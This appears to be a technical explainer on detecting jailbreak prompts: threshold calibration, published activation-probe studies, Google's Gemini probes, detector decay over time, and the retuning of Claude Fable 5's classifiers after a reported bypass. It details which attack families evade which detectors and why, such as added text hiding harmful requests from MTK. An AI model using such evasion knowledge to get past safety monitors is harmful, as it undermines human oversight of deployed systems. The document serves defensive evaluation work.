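Most off-the-shelf filters read text. A detector can also read a model's internal activations, as Anthropic's probe does. Research papers usually report the AUROC of such detectors, but an operator has to run them at a particular threshold. Researchers at the University at Albany found problems when they tested four published detectors at set thresholds, and Google DeepMind reported similar problems in building probes for its Gemini models.

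### Choosing a threshold

To set a threshold, an operator runs the detector on a set of harmless prompts, called the calibration set, and finds the score that only the permitted share of them exceeds:

threshold = the (1 − α) quantile of the calibration scores

where α is the false-positive budget. With 200 calibration prompts and a budget of 5%, ten prompts score above the threshold. The operator then runs the detector on other harmless prompts and counts how many it flags. That share is the realised false positive rate.

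The realised rate can miss the budget by chance, because ten prompts are a small sample. It can also miss because the new prompts differ from the calibration set, and collecting more prompts like the old ones won't fix that. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives the minimum number of independent harmless cases needed to be 95% confident that a threshold stays within its budget. The minimum is 59 for a 5% budget and 299 for a 1% budget, by the calculation used earlier for tests with no failures. With only that many cases, the operator has to set the threshold at the highest score in the calibration set, which may be too high to catch many attacks. The guarantee no longer holds if live traffic differs from the calibration set.

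### The detectors in the Albany study

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested four detectors that use a model's internal signals:

- MTK compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 reference prompts, half harmless and half harmful, at successive layers.
- GradSafe compares gradients, which describe how the model's weights would have to change to make a given reply more likely, with the gradients of known safe and unsafe prompts.
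- HiddenDetect measures how closely the activations resemble those that accompany a refusal.
- A linear probe, trained on MTK's reference prompts, scores the activations at one layer.

For comparison, they added a detector that uses only the text. It measures perplexity over short windows of text, meaning how improbable each window is according to a language model. They tested all five detectors on Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna, open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, against twelve families of published jailbreaks.

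MTK gets the most attention in the study. At each layer, it sorts the reference prompts by their distance from the new prompt and records the average position of the ten nearest harmless ones. The average is 5.5 if those ten fill the first ten places, and 8.5 if three harmful prompts come ahead of them all. A second program, trained only on harmless prompts, then scores how unusual the sequence of averages is.

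Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) introduced MTK in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* and reported a mean AUROC of 0.940. For one attack on Llama-2, they reported 95% recall at a 5% false positive rate, with the threshold calibrated on Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. The Albany researchers nearly reproduced this, with 92.9% recall and a false positive rate near 5% on other Dolly prompts, so the original result seems sound for that kind of harmless prompt.

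### From curated prompts to real users

Tehabsim and colleagues applied the Dolly thresholds to harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of real chatbot prompts. The intended false positive rate was 5%, but MTK's rate was 11.6% on Llama-3, 23.6% on Llama-2, 25.2% on Vicuna and 27.2% on Mistral. The researchers calculated that chance alone could plausibly produce a rate of up to about 9%, so all four results suggest a real difference between the Dolly and ToxicChat prompts. On a service with 10 million harmless exchanges a day, a rate of 27.2% would mean 2.7 million false alarms instead of the planned 500,000.

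The other detectors had the same problem. On WildChat prompts, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded the budget. The thresholds were too low because they were set using Dolly prompts, which received lower scores than real users' prompts. MTK and the linear probe also had Dolly prompts among their reference data, which may have made other Dolly prompts look especially normal. Mislabelled attacks probably don't explain the excess false alarms, because removing prompts with obvious jailbreak wording changed little. The small calibration set doesn't explain them either, because MTK had fewer false alarms when calibrated on equally small samples of ToxicChat.

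Gao found a similar gap with monitors for AI agents, where thresholds set for a 10% false-alarm rate produced rates of 18.7% to 20.0%. *SpecGuard* (2026), a paper on detecting hidden triggers planted in a model, likewise reports that the detection signal still worked after the traffic changed, but the threshold no longer did.

The remedy is to calibrate on real traffic. When Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated MTK on ToxicChat, its actual false positive rates fell to between 3.2% and 5.4%. Recall also fell, because much of the earlier recall had depended on a threshold that flagged far too many real users. Averaged over the twelve attack families, it dropped from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama-2 and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama-3.

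### Recall for each attack family

Detection rates varied widely between families, which the averages do not show. With the new threshold on Llama-3, MTK caught 95.6% of the prompts in one family but 0.2% of those in another, labeled SAA, although its AUROC for SAA was 0.918.

A detector can have an AUROC of 0.918 and still catch no attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate. Suppose every attack gets the same score and 8.2% of harmless prompts score higher. An attack then scores higher than a random harmless prompt 91.8% of the time, which gives the AUROC of 0.918. But a threshold that only 5% of harmless prompts exceed is above the attacks' score, so recall is zero. If the attack and harmless scores instead followed two bell curves of equal spread, the same AUROC would mean a recall of about 63% at that false-alarm rate.

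SAA on Llama-2 shows how sharply recall can change near the threshold. The researchers measured false positives on 500 harmless prompts.

| | Stricter threshold | Looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts flagged | 27 of 500 (5.4%) | 38 of 500 (7.6%) |
| SAA attacks flagged | 57 of 500 (11.4%) | 500 of 500 (100%) |

The looser threshold catches 443 more attacks and raises 11 more false alarms, because most of the attacks score in the narrow band between the two thresholds. At 10 million harmless exchanges a day, it would produce an extra 220,000 false alarms daily. The margin of error on the 5.4% is about ±2 percentage points, nearly as large as the gap between the columns. A different sample of calibration prompts could therefore have changed recall substantially without any change to the detector. The result on Llama-3, where the detector missed nearly every attack, was more stable.

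The 500 SAA prompts all contain the same underlying request, so they count as far fewer than 500 independent trials. To check whether this mattered, the researchers applied SAA to 850 different requests. MTK caught 11.2% of them on Llama-2, 0.7% on Llama-3 and 1.8% on Vicuna, but 99.9% on Mistral. When the researchers removed the text that SAA adds, MTK caught 93.5% of the same requests on Llama-2 and 96.9% on Llama-3, so on those two models the added text hid the requests from the detector.

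MTK misses some attacks partly because it looks for unusual patterns and does not measure harm directly. An attack can pass if its pattern is no more unusual than those of many harmless prompts. On every model except Mistral, when reference prompts were ranked by closeness, fewer harmful ones came ahead of the nearest harmless ones for SAA prompts than for ordinary harmless prompts.

Of the 16 combinations of internal detector and model, 11 had at least one sizeable family with an AUROC of 0.85 or more but a recall below 20%, and nine still did when SAA was left out. In a test of agents that Gao reports, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.922 caught none of 38 unsafe cases at a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms. Gao classed this small sample as insufficient, but catching none of 38 would be very unlikely if the true recall were much above 8%.

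In some other cases, the scores themselves were the problem. HiddenDetect had an AUROC of 0.090 for SAA on Llama-3, which means it usually scored the attacks below harmless prompts, and no reasonable threshold can fix that. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports both problems in detectors that look for malicious instructions in text. Some detectors missed nearly every attack hidden in documents even with a newly tuned threshold, while a language model used as a judge still separated attacks from harmless text and needed only a better threshold. An operator who sees low recall on an attack family can therefore check the AUROC for that family to decide whether to recalibrate the detector or replace it.

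### A stricter false-positive budget

Tehabsim and colleagues also tested a 1% budget, which they considered closer to what a deployed system needs. These are the results on Llama-2, with thresholds calibrated on real users' prompts.

| Detector | Mean AUROC | Mean recall, 1% budget | Mean recall, 5% budget | SAA recall, 5% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.935 | 12.5% | 57.0% | 11.4% |
| GradSafe | 0.937 | 22.0% | 69.7% | 81.2% |
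| HiddenDetect | 0.893 | 7.9% | 48.8% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe | 0.950 | 36.3% | 70.5% | 0.2% |
| Perplexity | 0.574 | 17.1% | 25.2% | 100.0% |

The perplexity detector's AUROC is little better than chance, but at the 1% budget it caught a larger average share of attacks than MTK because it caught almost all attacks in some families and almost none in others. It caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models, so it could usefully run beside an internal detector that misses those prompts.

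The highest mean recall that any internal detector reached at the 1% budget was 41.6%, by the linear probe on Llama-3, where its AUROC was 0.938. On the same model, MTK had a higher AUROC (0.962) and higher recall at the 5% budget, but its recall at the 1% budget was only 17.4%. A company that chose between the two by AUROC would have picked the worse detector for a strict budget.

Whether a 1% budget is strict depends on what happens after a flag. It is loose compared with the 0.05% of queries that Anthropic's full system flagged. A 5% budget is realistic for the first stage of a cascade, since Anthropic's probe escalated 5.5% of traffic. But the best mean recall in the study at 5% was 74.2%, and the whole cascade would not be able to exceed that.

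### Changing the reference prompts

An operator who finds that MTK misses a family of attacks might add examples of it to the reference prompts. To test this, Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the 800 harmful reference prompts with SAA-style prompts that were not among the attacks used for scoring. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary harmful prompts. They retrained the detector and recalibrated its 5% threshold each time, then averaged the results over three sets of reference prompts.

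| Model | SAA recall, before → after | Mean recall on the other eleven families, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0% → 70.6% | 61.0% → 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% → 100% | 78.5% → 72.7% |
| Mistral | 43.8% → 32.4% | 47.2% → 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% → 100% | 56.3% → 49.2% |

The change closed the gap on Llama-3 and Vicuna, but recall on the other attack families fell by about six or seven percentage points on average. The control barely changed the results on either model, so the SAA-style prompts caused the shift. On Llama-2, the control reduced recall on the other families just as much, so the loss there may have come from removing the old prompts. On Mistral, the change made everything worse.

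Adding reference prompts can lower recall on other families because it changes the scores of harmless prompts as well as attacks, so the threshold has to move to stay within the false-alarm budget. On Llama-3, mean recall over all twelve families rose from 72.0% to 75.0% even though some families lost coverage, so an operator who checked only the mean would have missed the loss. A release test for this kind of detector needs a minimum recall for each family.

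MTK's results also depend on which reference prompts are drawn. With the test prompts held fixed, its recall on SAA for Mistral ranged from 0% to 100% across random draws of reference prompts. Zhang and colleagues' software comes with one random seed per model, which determines choices such as the reference prompts. Among about 50 seeds, the supplied one had the highest mean AUROC on three models and the second highest on the fourth. A seed picked at random would rank first on a given model only about one time in fifty. Tehabsim and colleagues draw no conclusion about how the seeds were chosen, but they recommend reporting results over many draws.

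### How far the Albany results apply

Large companies run newer and much bigger models than these four, and their detectors may separate attacks from harmless prompts better. The researchers had to adapt HiddenDetect, and GradSafe on every model except Llama-2, so those results may understate how well the original methods work. The averages weight the twelve families equally, even though one contains only 19 prompts and several contain 500.

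The researchers used published attacks that nobody had optimised against these detectors, and a determined attacker would probably evade them more often. However, the researchers counted attack prompts rather than harm prevented. A missed prompt does no damage if the model refuses it or gives a useless answer, so a recall of 0.2% does not mean that 99.8% of attackers got what they wanted. When the researchers read 40 responses that an automated judge had marked as harmful, only three met a stricter test of giving help that someone could act on.

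### Google's probes and very long prompts

The thresholds in the Albany study failed when harmless prompts changed. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found a comparable failure when prompts grew longer. They trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using 3,175 examples, most of them short single prompts. They then tested the probes on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, with a harmful request placed before, after or within large amounts of ordinary computer code.

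The simplest probe scores every token and averages the scores. If a harmful request of 100 tokens scores +10 per token and the surrounding 900,000 tokens score −1 each, the average is almost exactly −1, so the request barely changes it. In Google's test, this probe missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of long ones. An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight than others, still missed 87.88% of the long attacks.

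Taking the highest score instead of the average solves that problem but makes false alarms more likely on long prompts, because the probe has hundreds of thousands of chances to raise one. If each token had a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly triggering the probe, independently of the others, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would have a 59% chance of being flagged. Gao describes the same effect in agents, where a 5% false positive rate per check becomes 40.1% over ten independent checks. One of Google's designs that relied on the highest scores missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82.14% of harmless long prompts.

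The design Kramár and colleagues selected takes a weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages, so a single odd token has less influence but a short harmful passage still stands out. They also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly has a language model rewrite programs and keeps the best, to search through about 2,500 designs.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Ordinary short prompts flagged |
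|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99.13% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 1.05% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 0.3% |
| Highest score (MultiMax) | 0.4% | 7.76% | 15.31% | 0.3% |
| Selected probe | 3.03% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 0.7% |
| AlphaEvolve's design | 4.76% | 1.72% | 9.74% | 0.1% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 6.06% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 0.3% |

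The attention probe trained on long prompts missed the fewest long attacks among detectors that flagged fewer than 2% of harmless long prompts, but training it cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts. A better design achieved most of this gain. The difference between the selected probe and AlphaEvolve's design is too small to interpret. The paper lists 1,718 long attacks in the test, but the researchers removed many that overlapped with training data, and the published percentages fit a set of only 231. If the set had 231 attacks, the two designs missed 7 and 11 of them. AlphaEvolve also used some long prompts to choose among designs, which could have given its design an advantage.

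Google also tested changes other than long prompts. The selected probe missed 26.25% of attacks spread over several turns, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 13.51%. For attacks that a language model had disguised, the probe missed 42.46% and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.65%. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the detector.

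### Weights in place of a budget

Google's researchers did not fix a false-positive budget for these tests. They chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates on a separate validation set:

weighted error = Σ(weight × error rate) / Σ(weights)

Missed attacks had a weight of 5, false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions a weight of 2, and false alarms on ordinary prompts a weight of 50. A rise of one percentage point in false alarms on ordinary prompts therefore counted as much as a rise of ten points in the miss rate on a set of attacks. The weights make the trade-off explicit but don't cap either error, so an outsider can't check whether the detector met its target, as they could with a 5% budget.

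The choice of weights has a large effect. Kramár and colleagues first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, then changed it after seeing very high miss rates, and published both sets of results. With the new weights, their selected type of probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, up from 0.21%, but its miss rate fell from 9.96% to 3.03% on long attacks and from 69.61% to 42.46% on disguised ones.

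### Combining the probe with a language model

Google also tested a cascade with two thresholds. It passes prompts that the probe scores below the lower threshold and flags those that score above the upper one. Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies only the prompts in between. In Anthropic's cascade, by contrast, every exchange that the probe flags as suspicious gets a second check. Google's cascade saves computation by skipping that check for scores above the upper threshold, but this leaves the probe's highest-scoring false alarms uncorrected. Gemini also doesn't check long attacks that score below the lower threshold, so the probe still has to handle long prompts.

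A cascade of the selected probe and Flash had a lower weighted error than either alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on every prompt. The uncertainty ranges are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy. The size of the saving is hard to reproduce from the reported figures. The paper says the cascade sent about 8% of prompts to Flash, which would cost about one-twelfth as much as sending all of them if prompts were equally long. An appendix puts the share at about 3%, which would reduce the cost to about one thirty-third. The remaining difference could arise if the prompts sent to Flash were shorter than average.

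Kramár and colleagues say the findings informed the probes Google has since deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini. They do not identify the deployed design or its threshold, or say whether a flag blocks the prompt or only raises an alert. They tested only user inputs, not the model's answers. The 0.7% in the table comes from coding prompts in a research test, so it can't be used to estimate how often Gemini's deployed probes flag harmless requests.

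## How detectors decay as attacks change

A detector can get worse even when nobody changes it, because attackers move on to prompts unlike those in its training data. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on one month of jailbreaks and tested it on those from the next nine months. Its false negative rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%, at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

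### How the researchers dated the attacks

The dataset runs from late February to late December 2023 and contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts. The paper describes it as real user interactions. That is true of the harmless prompts, which come from WildChat, but only partly true of the attacks. To find jailbreaks among the WildChat prompts, the researchers had an open model answer every prompt, ran a moderation filter over the answers, and read the 1,200 prompts whose answers it flagged. They found and relabelled 54 jailbreaks.

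About 3,000 of the jailbreaks are simulated, using templates from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreak templates and voted on them. Piet and colleagues used 188 archived copies of the site to estimate each template's votes day by day, then drew ten templates for every day. About half the draws favoured the templates with the most votes, to imitate novices who use whatever is well known. The rest favoured templates that were gaining votes fastest, to imitate people who follow the latest attacks. The other 900 jailbreaks are dated posts from forums and prompt-sharing sites. These came from an earlier dataset with unreliable labels, so the researchers relabelled them, largely by hand, and kept only universal jailbreaks. They then added a harmful question to every template that lacked one.

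Those 3,000 draws came from only 74 templates, so they amount to far fewer than 3,000 independent trials. An average month has about 390 jailbreaks, so a 5.5% miss rate is about 21 prompts, which could all come from one or two templates. The sampling rule also makes change look gradual, because a popular old template keeps its votes and continues to be drawn, while real attackers may drop a template the day it stops working.

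How much the detector decays depends on its operating point. At a looser false positive rate of 1%, it missed 2.5% of jailbreaks in the last month instead of 5.5%.

### Retraining on the detector's own labels

Having people label every new prompt would keep a detector current, but it would be very expensive. Piet and colleagues tried a cheaper method, which they call continuous detection.

1. People label the first month of prompts, and the researchers train a small language model on them as a classifier.
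2. The classifier scores all the prompts that arrive over the following week.
3. The researchers treat its verdicts as correct and add the newly labelled prompts to the training data.
4. They train a new classifier on everything collected so far and use it for the next week.

An operator would also have to reset the threshold after each round, because the new classifier may score the same prompt differently. The researchers compared classifiers at equal false positive rates, apparently by using the test labels to choose each threshold. The operator of a live service has to choose the threshold beforehand, and Tehabsim and colleagues found that a threshold that suits one set of harmless prompts may not suit another.

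The table gives the share of jailbreaks missed. The first results column covers only the last month, and the other two cover the whole test period.

| Retraining interval | Own labels, after one month of human labels (0.1% false positives) | Own labels, after one week of human labels (0.3% false positives) | Human labels throughout (0.3% false positives) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 5.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
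| Weekly | 0.3% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| Monthly | 0.3% | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| Every two months | not reported | 4.5% | 0.4% |

When humans labelled the data for the first month, retraining monthly worked as well as retraining weekly. When they labelled only the first week, weekly retraining removed less than half of the misses, and retraining every two months removed none. With human labels throughout, how often the detector was retrained hardly mattered, so wrong labels did more damage than infrequent retraining. The researchers ran most of these experiments only once, so small differences in the results may be noise.

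Attempts to save computation mostly failed. When the researchers retrained the classifier on only the half of the data it was least sure about, it missed 2.2% of jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate, slightly more than the 2.0% it missed without retraining. A model about a third of the size missed 5.4% with its own labels but only 0.3% with human ones.

Training on all the old data also helps a filter keep detecting older threats. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) warns that updating a filter for a new threat can make it worse at detecting older ones, but that full retraining is very expensive. Piet and colleagues chose full retraining and acknowledge that the training set, and so the cost of retraining, would keep growing over several years.

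### What self-labelling cannot correct

Self-labelling works when attacks change slowly. If a new jailbreak is similar enough to old ones for the classifier to flag it, the prompt enters the training data with the right label. The next classifier can then recognise jailbreaks that differ slightly more from the originals. But if the classifier misses a jailbreak, the prompt enters the data labelled as harmless, and retraining reinforces the mistake.

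The researchers tested this weakness with two automated attack methods missing from the dataset. Of the prompts that drew harmful answers, the continuous detector caught 14% from one method and 10% from the other. The researchers also assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector. An attacker who did might deliberately send prompts that it would mislabel.

The method may also depend on how common attacks are. Jailbreaks make up about a sixth of the dataset, or roughly 90 a week alongside 450 harmless prompts. With a recall of 99.7% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the classifier would produce less than one wrong label a week. The service in the earlier example has 10 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful. There, the same classifier would correctly label about 100 attacks a day but also label 10,000 harmless exchanges as attacks. Training on those labels could make the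 next classifier flag ordinary users. A second, more accurate check could remove most of the false alarms before training, but Piet and colleagues did not test one, and they leave noisy labels to future work.

### A detector that tests what a prompt does

The researchers built a second detector, which they call active monitoring, for attacks unlike any in the training data. It checks whether a prompt makes a model misbehave, regardless of whether the prompt looks like a known jailbreak.

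A moderation filter first looks for harmful answers. When it finds one, a language model separates the prompt into the harmful question and the text around it. The detector then combines the surrounding text with ten other questions that the test model normally refuses, each about a different kind of harm. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the detector classifies the prompt as a jailbreak.

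This approach needs no training or human labels, and Piet and colleagues saw no decay over the ten months. It caught 79% and 51% of the successful prompts from the two automated methods, while the continuous detector caught 14% and 10%. On the main dataset, it caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that drew a harmful answer and 81.5% of all attempts. The 81.5% figure matters less because many of the missed attempts had failed.

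The false positive rate was 1%, ten times the rate at which the continuous detector did well. On the service with 10 million exchanges a day, that would mean 100,000 false alarms a day. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take more than 1,000 full-time staff. Some of the false alarms in the test came from harmless text with words such as "wound" or "abuse". Others occurred because the test model, Mistral 7B, sometimes answered harmful questions without a jailbreak. A model that refuses more reliably should cause fewer false alarms.

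Active monitoring also needs about a dozen extra model calls for each suspicious prompt and starts only after the model has answered, so it suits alerts better than blocking. The researchers consider it too error-prone to label training data automatically, but suggest that analysts could use it to find new attacks and add them to the continuous detector's training set. When they used it to recheck everything the continuous detector had passed, recall rose from 99.8% to 99.9% and the false positive rate from 1% to 1.1%. This would not be worthwhile when attacks are rare, because the added false alarms would outnumber the extra attacks caught.

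### Turning decay into a maintenance target

Piet and colleagues wanted very few false positives but set no limit on missed attacks. Suppose an operator wants to miss no more than 1% of jailbreaks. If the miss rate grows steadily from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months, then

miss rate after t months = 0.2% + 0.59% × t

It passes 1% after 1.36 months, or about six weeks. A limit of 0.5% would give the operator only about two weeks to train and test the replacement.

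The estimate that the miss rate passes 1% after six weeks assumes steady growth. The reported curve shows misses rising over the nine months, but each point averages 28 days, which would smooth over a sudden jump. A straight line from 0.2% to 5.5% would average 2.85%, while the detector's reported average was 4.2%, which suggests that much of the decay came early. If the miss rate rose quickly and then levelled off, with the same start, end and average, it would pass 1% after about twelve days. The uncertainty on the 4.2% is ±2 percentage points over ten training runs, so the data don't rule out steady growth, but six weeks is an optimistic estimate.

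The data are also old. The paper appeared in April 2025, but its attacks date from 2023, when people wrote most jailbreaks by hand and shared them publicly. It also excludes attacks that run over several turns or work for only one request, which may change at different speeds. The paper is therefore more useful for its method of deriving a schedule than for its six-week figure.

Scheduled updates only limit how old a detector gets. To check that the miss rate is still below 1%, the operator has to repeat the earlier 300-attack test using recent attacks from red teams, bounties or public forums. A newly reported weakness can also force an update between scheduled ones, as it did for Claude Fable 5's classifiers.

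### Watching for change without labels

Instead of retraining on a fixed schedule, a team can retrain when the traffic appears to change. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, compared a classifier's most recent 100 or 200 scores with scores from an earlier reference period and raised an alarm when the two distributions differed too much. The method requires no labels and detected 86.8% of the changes in the experiment, after an average of about 40 prompts with the 100-score window.

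Those changes were much larger than most services would see, because the stream switched from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. If one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, a window of 100 scores will almost never contain an attack. Leong also notes that the experiment measured changes in scores, not lost accuracy. False alarms rose 5.4-fold on more varied harmless traffic when the monitor was not recalibrated on that traffic.

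*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that looks for new attack methods in a stream of attack prompts. The monitor compares the model's activations for each prompt with those for every known method, then averages the evidence over the last ten prompts. It raises an alarm when even the best-matching known method has a poor average match three times in a row. At least 12 prompts from the new method are needed for all three averages to contain only that method's prompts.

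The monitor detected 45.8% of unseen methods. A version that accumulates evidence over the whole stream detected 64.8%, but older prompts can still influence its decisions after the attacker changes method. When either version was added to an existing detector, the share of originally successful attacks that were escalated rose by 7 to 10 percentage points. To use either version, an operator would first have to separate attacks from ordinary traffic, perhaps by tracking suspicious accounts. Qian and colleagues cite the decay that Piet and colleagues found, but neither Qian's group nor Leong repeats the measurement on newer attacks with known dates.

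### Learning from a single example

Once someone finds a new attack, the operator needs a filter to stop similar ones. In *Rapid Response*, a project involving Anthropic researchers, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how few examples this takes. They used six attack strategies against three models, each with Meta's Llama Guard 2 screening its input. For each strategy, they gave the defence one successful example and had a language model write up to 1,000 variations. They then trained the filter on these and on harmless prompts, and reset its threshold to keep the refusal rate roughly unchanged.

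New attacks using the same strategies succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before. When the researchers altered the strategies in ways the filter had not seen, attacks still succeeded less than 1/15 as often. Averaged over both kinds of attack, about 1.3% succeeded when the researchers trained the filter on the full set of variations of the original examples, compared with 12% when they trained it on repeated copies of the originals. A defence that searched for patterns in the text did well on the original strategies but much worse on the altered ones.

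Refusals of harmless prompts rose only slightly, but both the training and test prompts came from WildChat, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may have partly adapted to that collection. The researchers also chose the altered strategies in advance instead of collecting them from attackers responding to the new filter, so the fifteenfold reduction may not hold against people who keep adapting.

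The experiment also assumes the operator will notice a successful attack quickly. Peng and colleagues measured how many examples the defence needed, but not how long it took to find one. They warn that rapid response may be inadequate if a single answer can cause serious harm. Rapid response works better where an attacker needs many answers over a long period, which is also the assumption behind Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards.

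The paper dates from November 2024, and the models it defended included GPT-4o and Llama 3. Anthropic later tested the same approach on its own classifiers against stronger attacks, but used thousands of examples. Newer systems automate more of the process. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a small production filter that was updated six times, each time because the system had confirmed a new form of jailbreak or a new category of harm in live traffic. The current filter helps select the data for its successor, so it could pass on its blind spots, much as self-labelling does. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a system that searches for new public jailbreak datasets, so it cannot find unpublished attacks. The operator sets how often it searches, such as weekly or monthly, and the system uses signs of popularity to choose among the datasets.

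## The suspension and retuning of Claude Fable 5's classifiers

An operator may also have to change a classifier because somebody else has found a gap in it and told the government, as happened to Anthropic in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5, the public version, had classifiers that sent flagged requests to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. Anthropic withdrew both versions three days later.

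### From launch to return

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives the fullest account of the withdrawal, much of it from unnamed sources. On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report in which Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. Anthropic had told the government about the planned launch several times, and a source close to the company said the government had not objected. According to PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with White House officials himself.

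Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no details. At about 5:30 p.m., the White House sent a letter placing the models under export controls, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access.

The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it suspended access for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. On 26 June, the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

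Fable 5 was therefore unavailable for more than 18 days. A 99.9% availability objective allows about two hours of downtime in a quarter, so the suspension lasted roughly 200 times longer than the objective allows. A dispute over one bypass kept users from the model for far longer than a crashed classifier normally would.

### How dangerous the bypass was

Amazon's researchers had used Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic tested whether other models could do the same. Many less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it named in the exploit test, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed only routine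 defensive work and none of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart.

Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. The trade publication Techzine also considered the bypass minor at most, though it acknowledged knowing little about the specifics.

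A government official told Axios that other models did not count as national security threats because none surpassed the bar set by Mythos. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the shutdown would never have happened if the company had not dismissed the problem as isolated and had instead moved to fix it or pause access.

Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about the technique itself, because someone might have used it to find flaws that only Fable 5 could detect. Anthropic did not publish how many harder targets it had tried, or whether it had told the weaker models where in the code to look. An official worried about Fable 5's full abilities could reasonably want those answers before accepting that the bypass was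 harmless.

### The demand for no jailbreaks

Myle reports in *The White House Wants Anthropic to Block All Jailbreaks* that the White House demanded that nobody be able to jailbreak the model. Security researchers replied that this was technically impossible and that the standard would halt the deployment of every frontier model. Myle suggests that controlling who gets access and logging what they do would be more realistic.

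No test could show that a model met this demand, though a single working jailbreak would prove that it had failed. If a tester tried 30,000 independent attacks and the pipeline blocked them all, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate would still be 0.01%. At that rate, an attacker who made about 7,000 independent attempts would have an even chance of success.

Anthropic also thinks complete robustness is probably impossible. On the day the government lifted the controls, the company said it expected people to find more jailbreaks, many of them minor and some able to unlock specific harmful behaviour. The government therefore seems to have accepted that some jailbreaks would remain, although neither side published a numerical standard that Fable 5 had to meet.

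### The safety margin

Some harmful cyber requests look almost the same as harmless ones. To catch more of the harmful ones, Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably benign. It calls these blocked requests the safety margin, and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

A simple model shows why a wide margin affects so many legitimate users. Suppose the scores of harmful and harmless cyber requests follow two bell curves of equal spread, with averages 2.7 standard deviations apart, the separation estimated earlier for GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards. Each threshold then gives the following rates.

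| Harmful requests caught | Harmless cyber requests blocked |
|---|---|
| 90% | 8% |
| 95% | 15% |
| 99% | 35% |
| 99.9% | 65% |

Raising recall from 90% to 95% blocks another 7% of harmless requests, but raising it from 99% to 99.9% blocks another 30%. These figures come from an example in which all the harmless requests concern cybersecurity, not from measurements of Fable 5. Requests for recipes or help with an essay would score much lower and rarely come near the threshold.

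The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. If a jailbreak makes a request look slightly safer to the classifier, a narrow margin would let through a harmful request that was just above the threshold. With a wide margin, the same change lets through only requests that were probably harmless anyway, and a jailbreak has to disguise a clearly harmful request much more thoroughly to get it past the classifier. Anthropic believes that every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June was a minor one that made requests look only slightly safer.

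In July, Anthropic published a list of what the cyber classifiers should block.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
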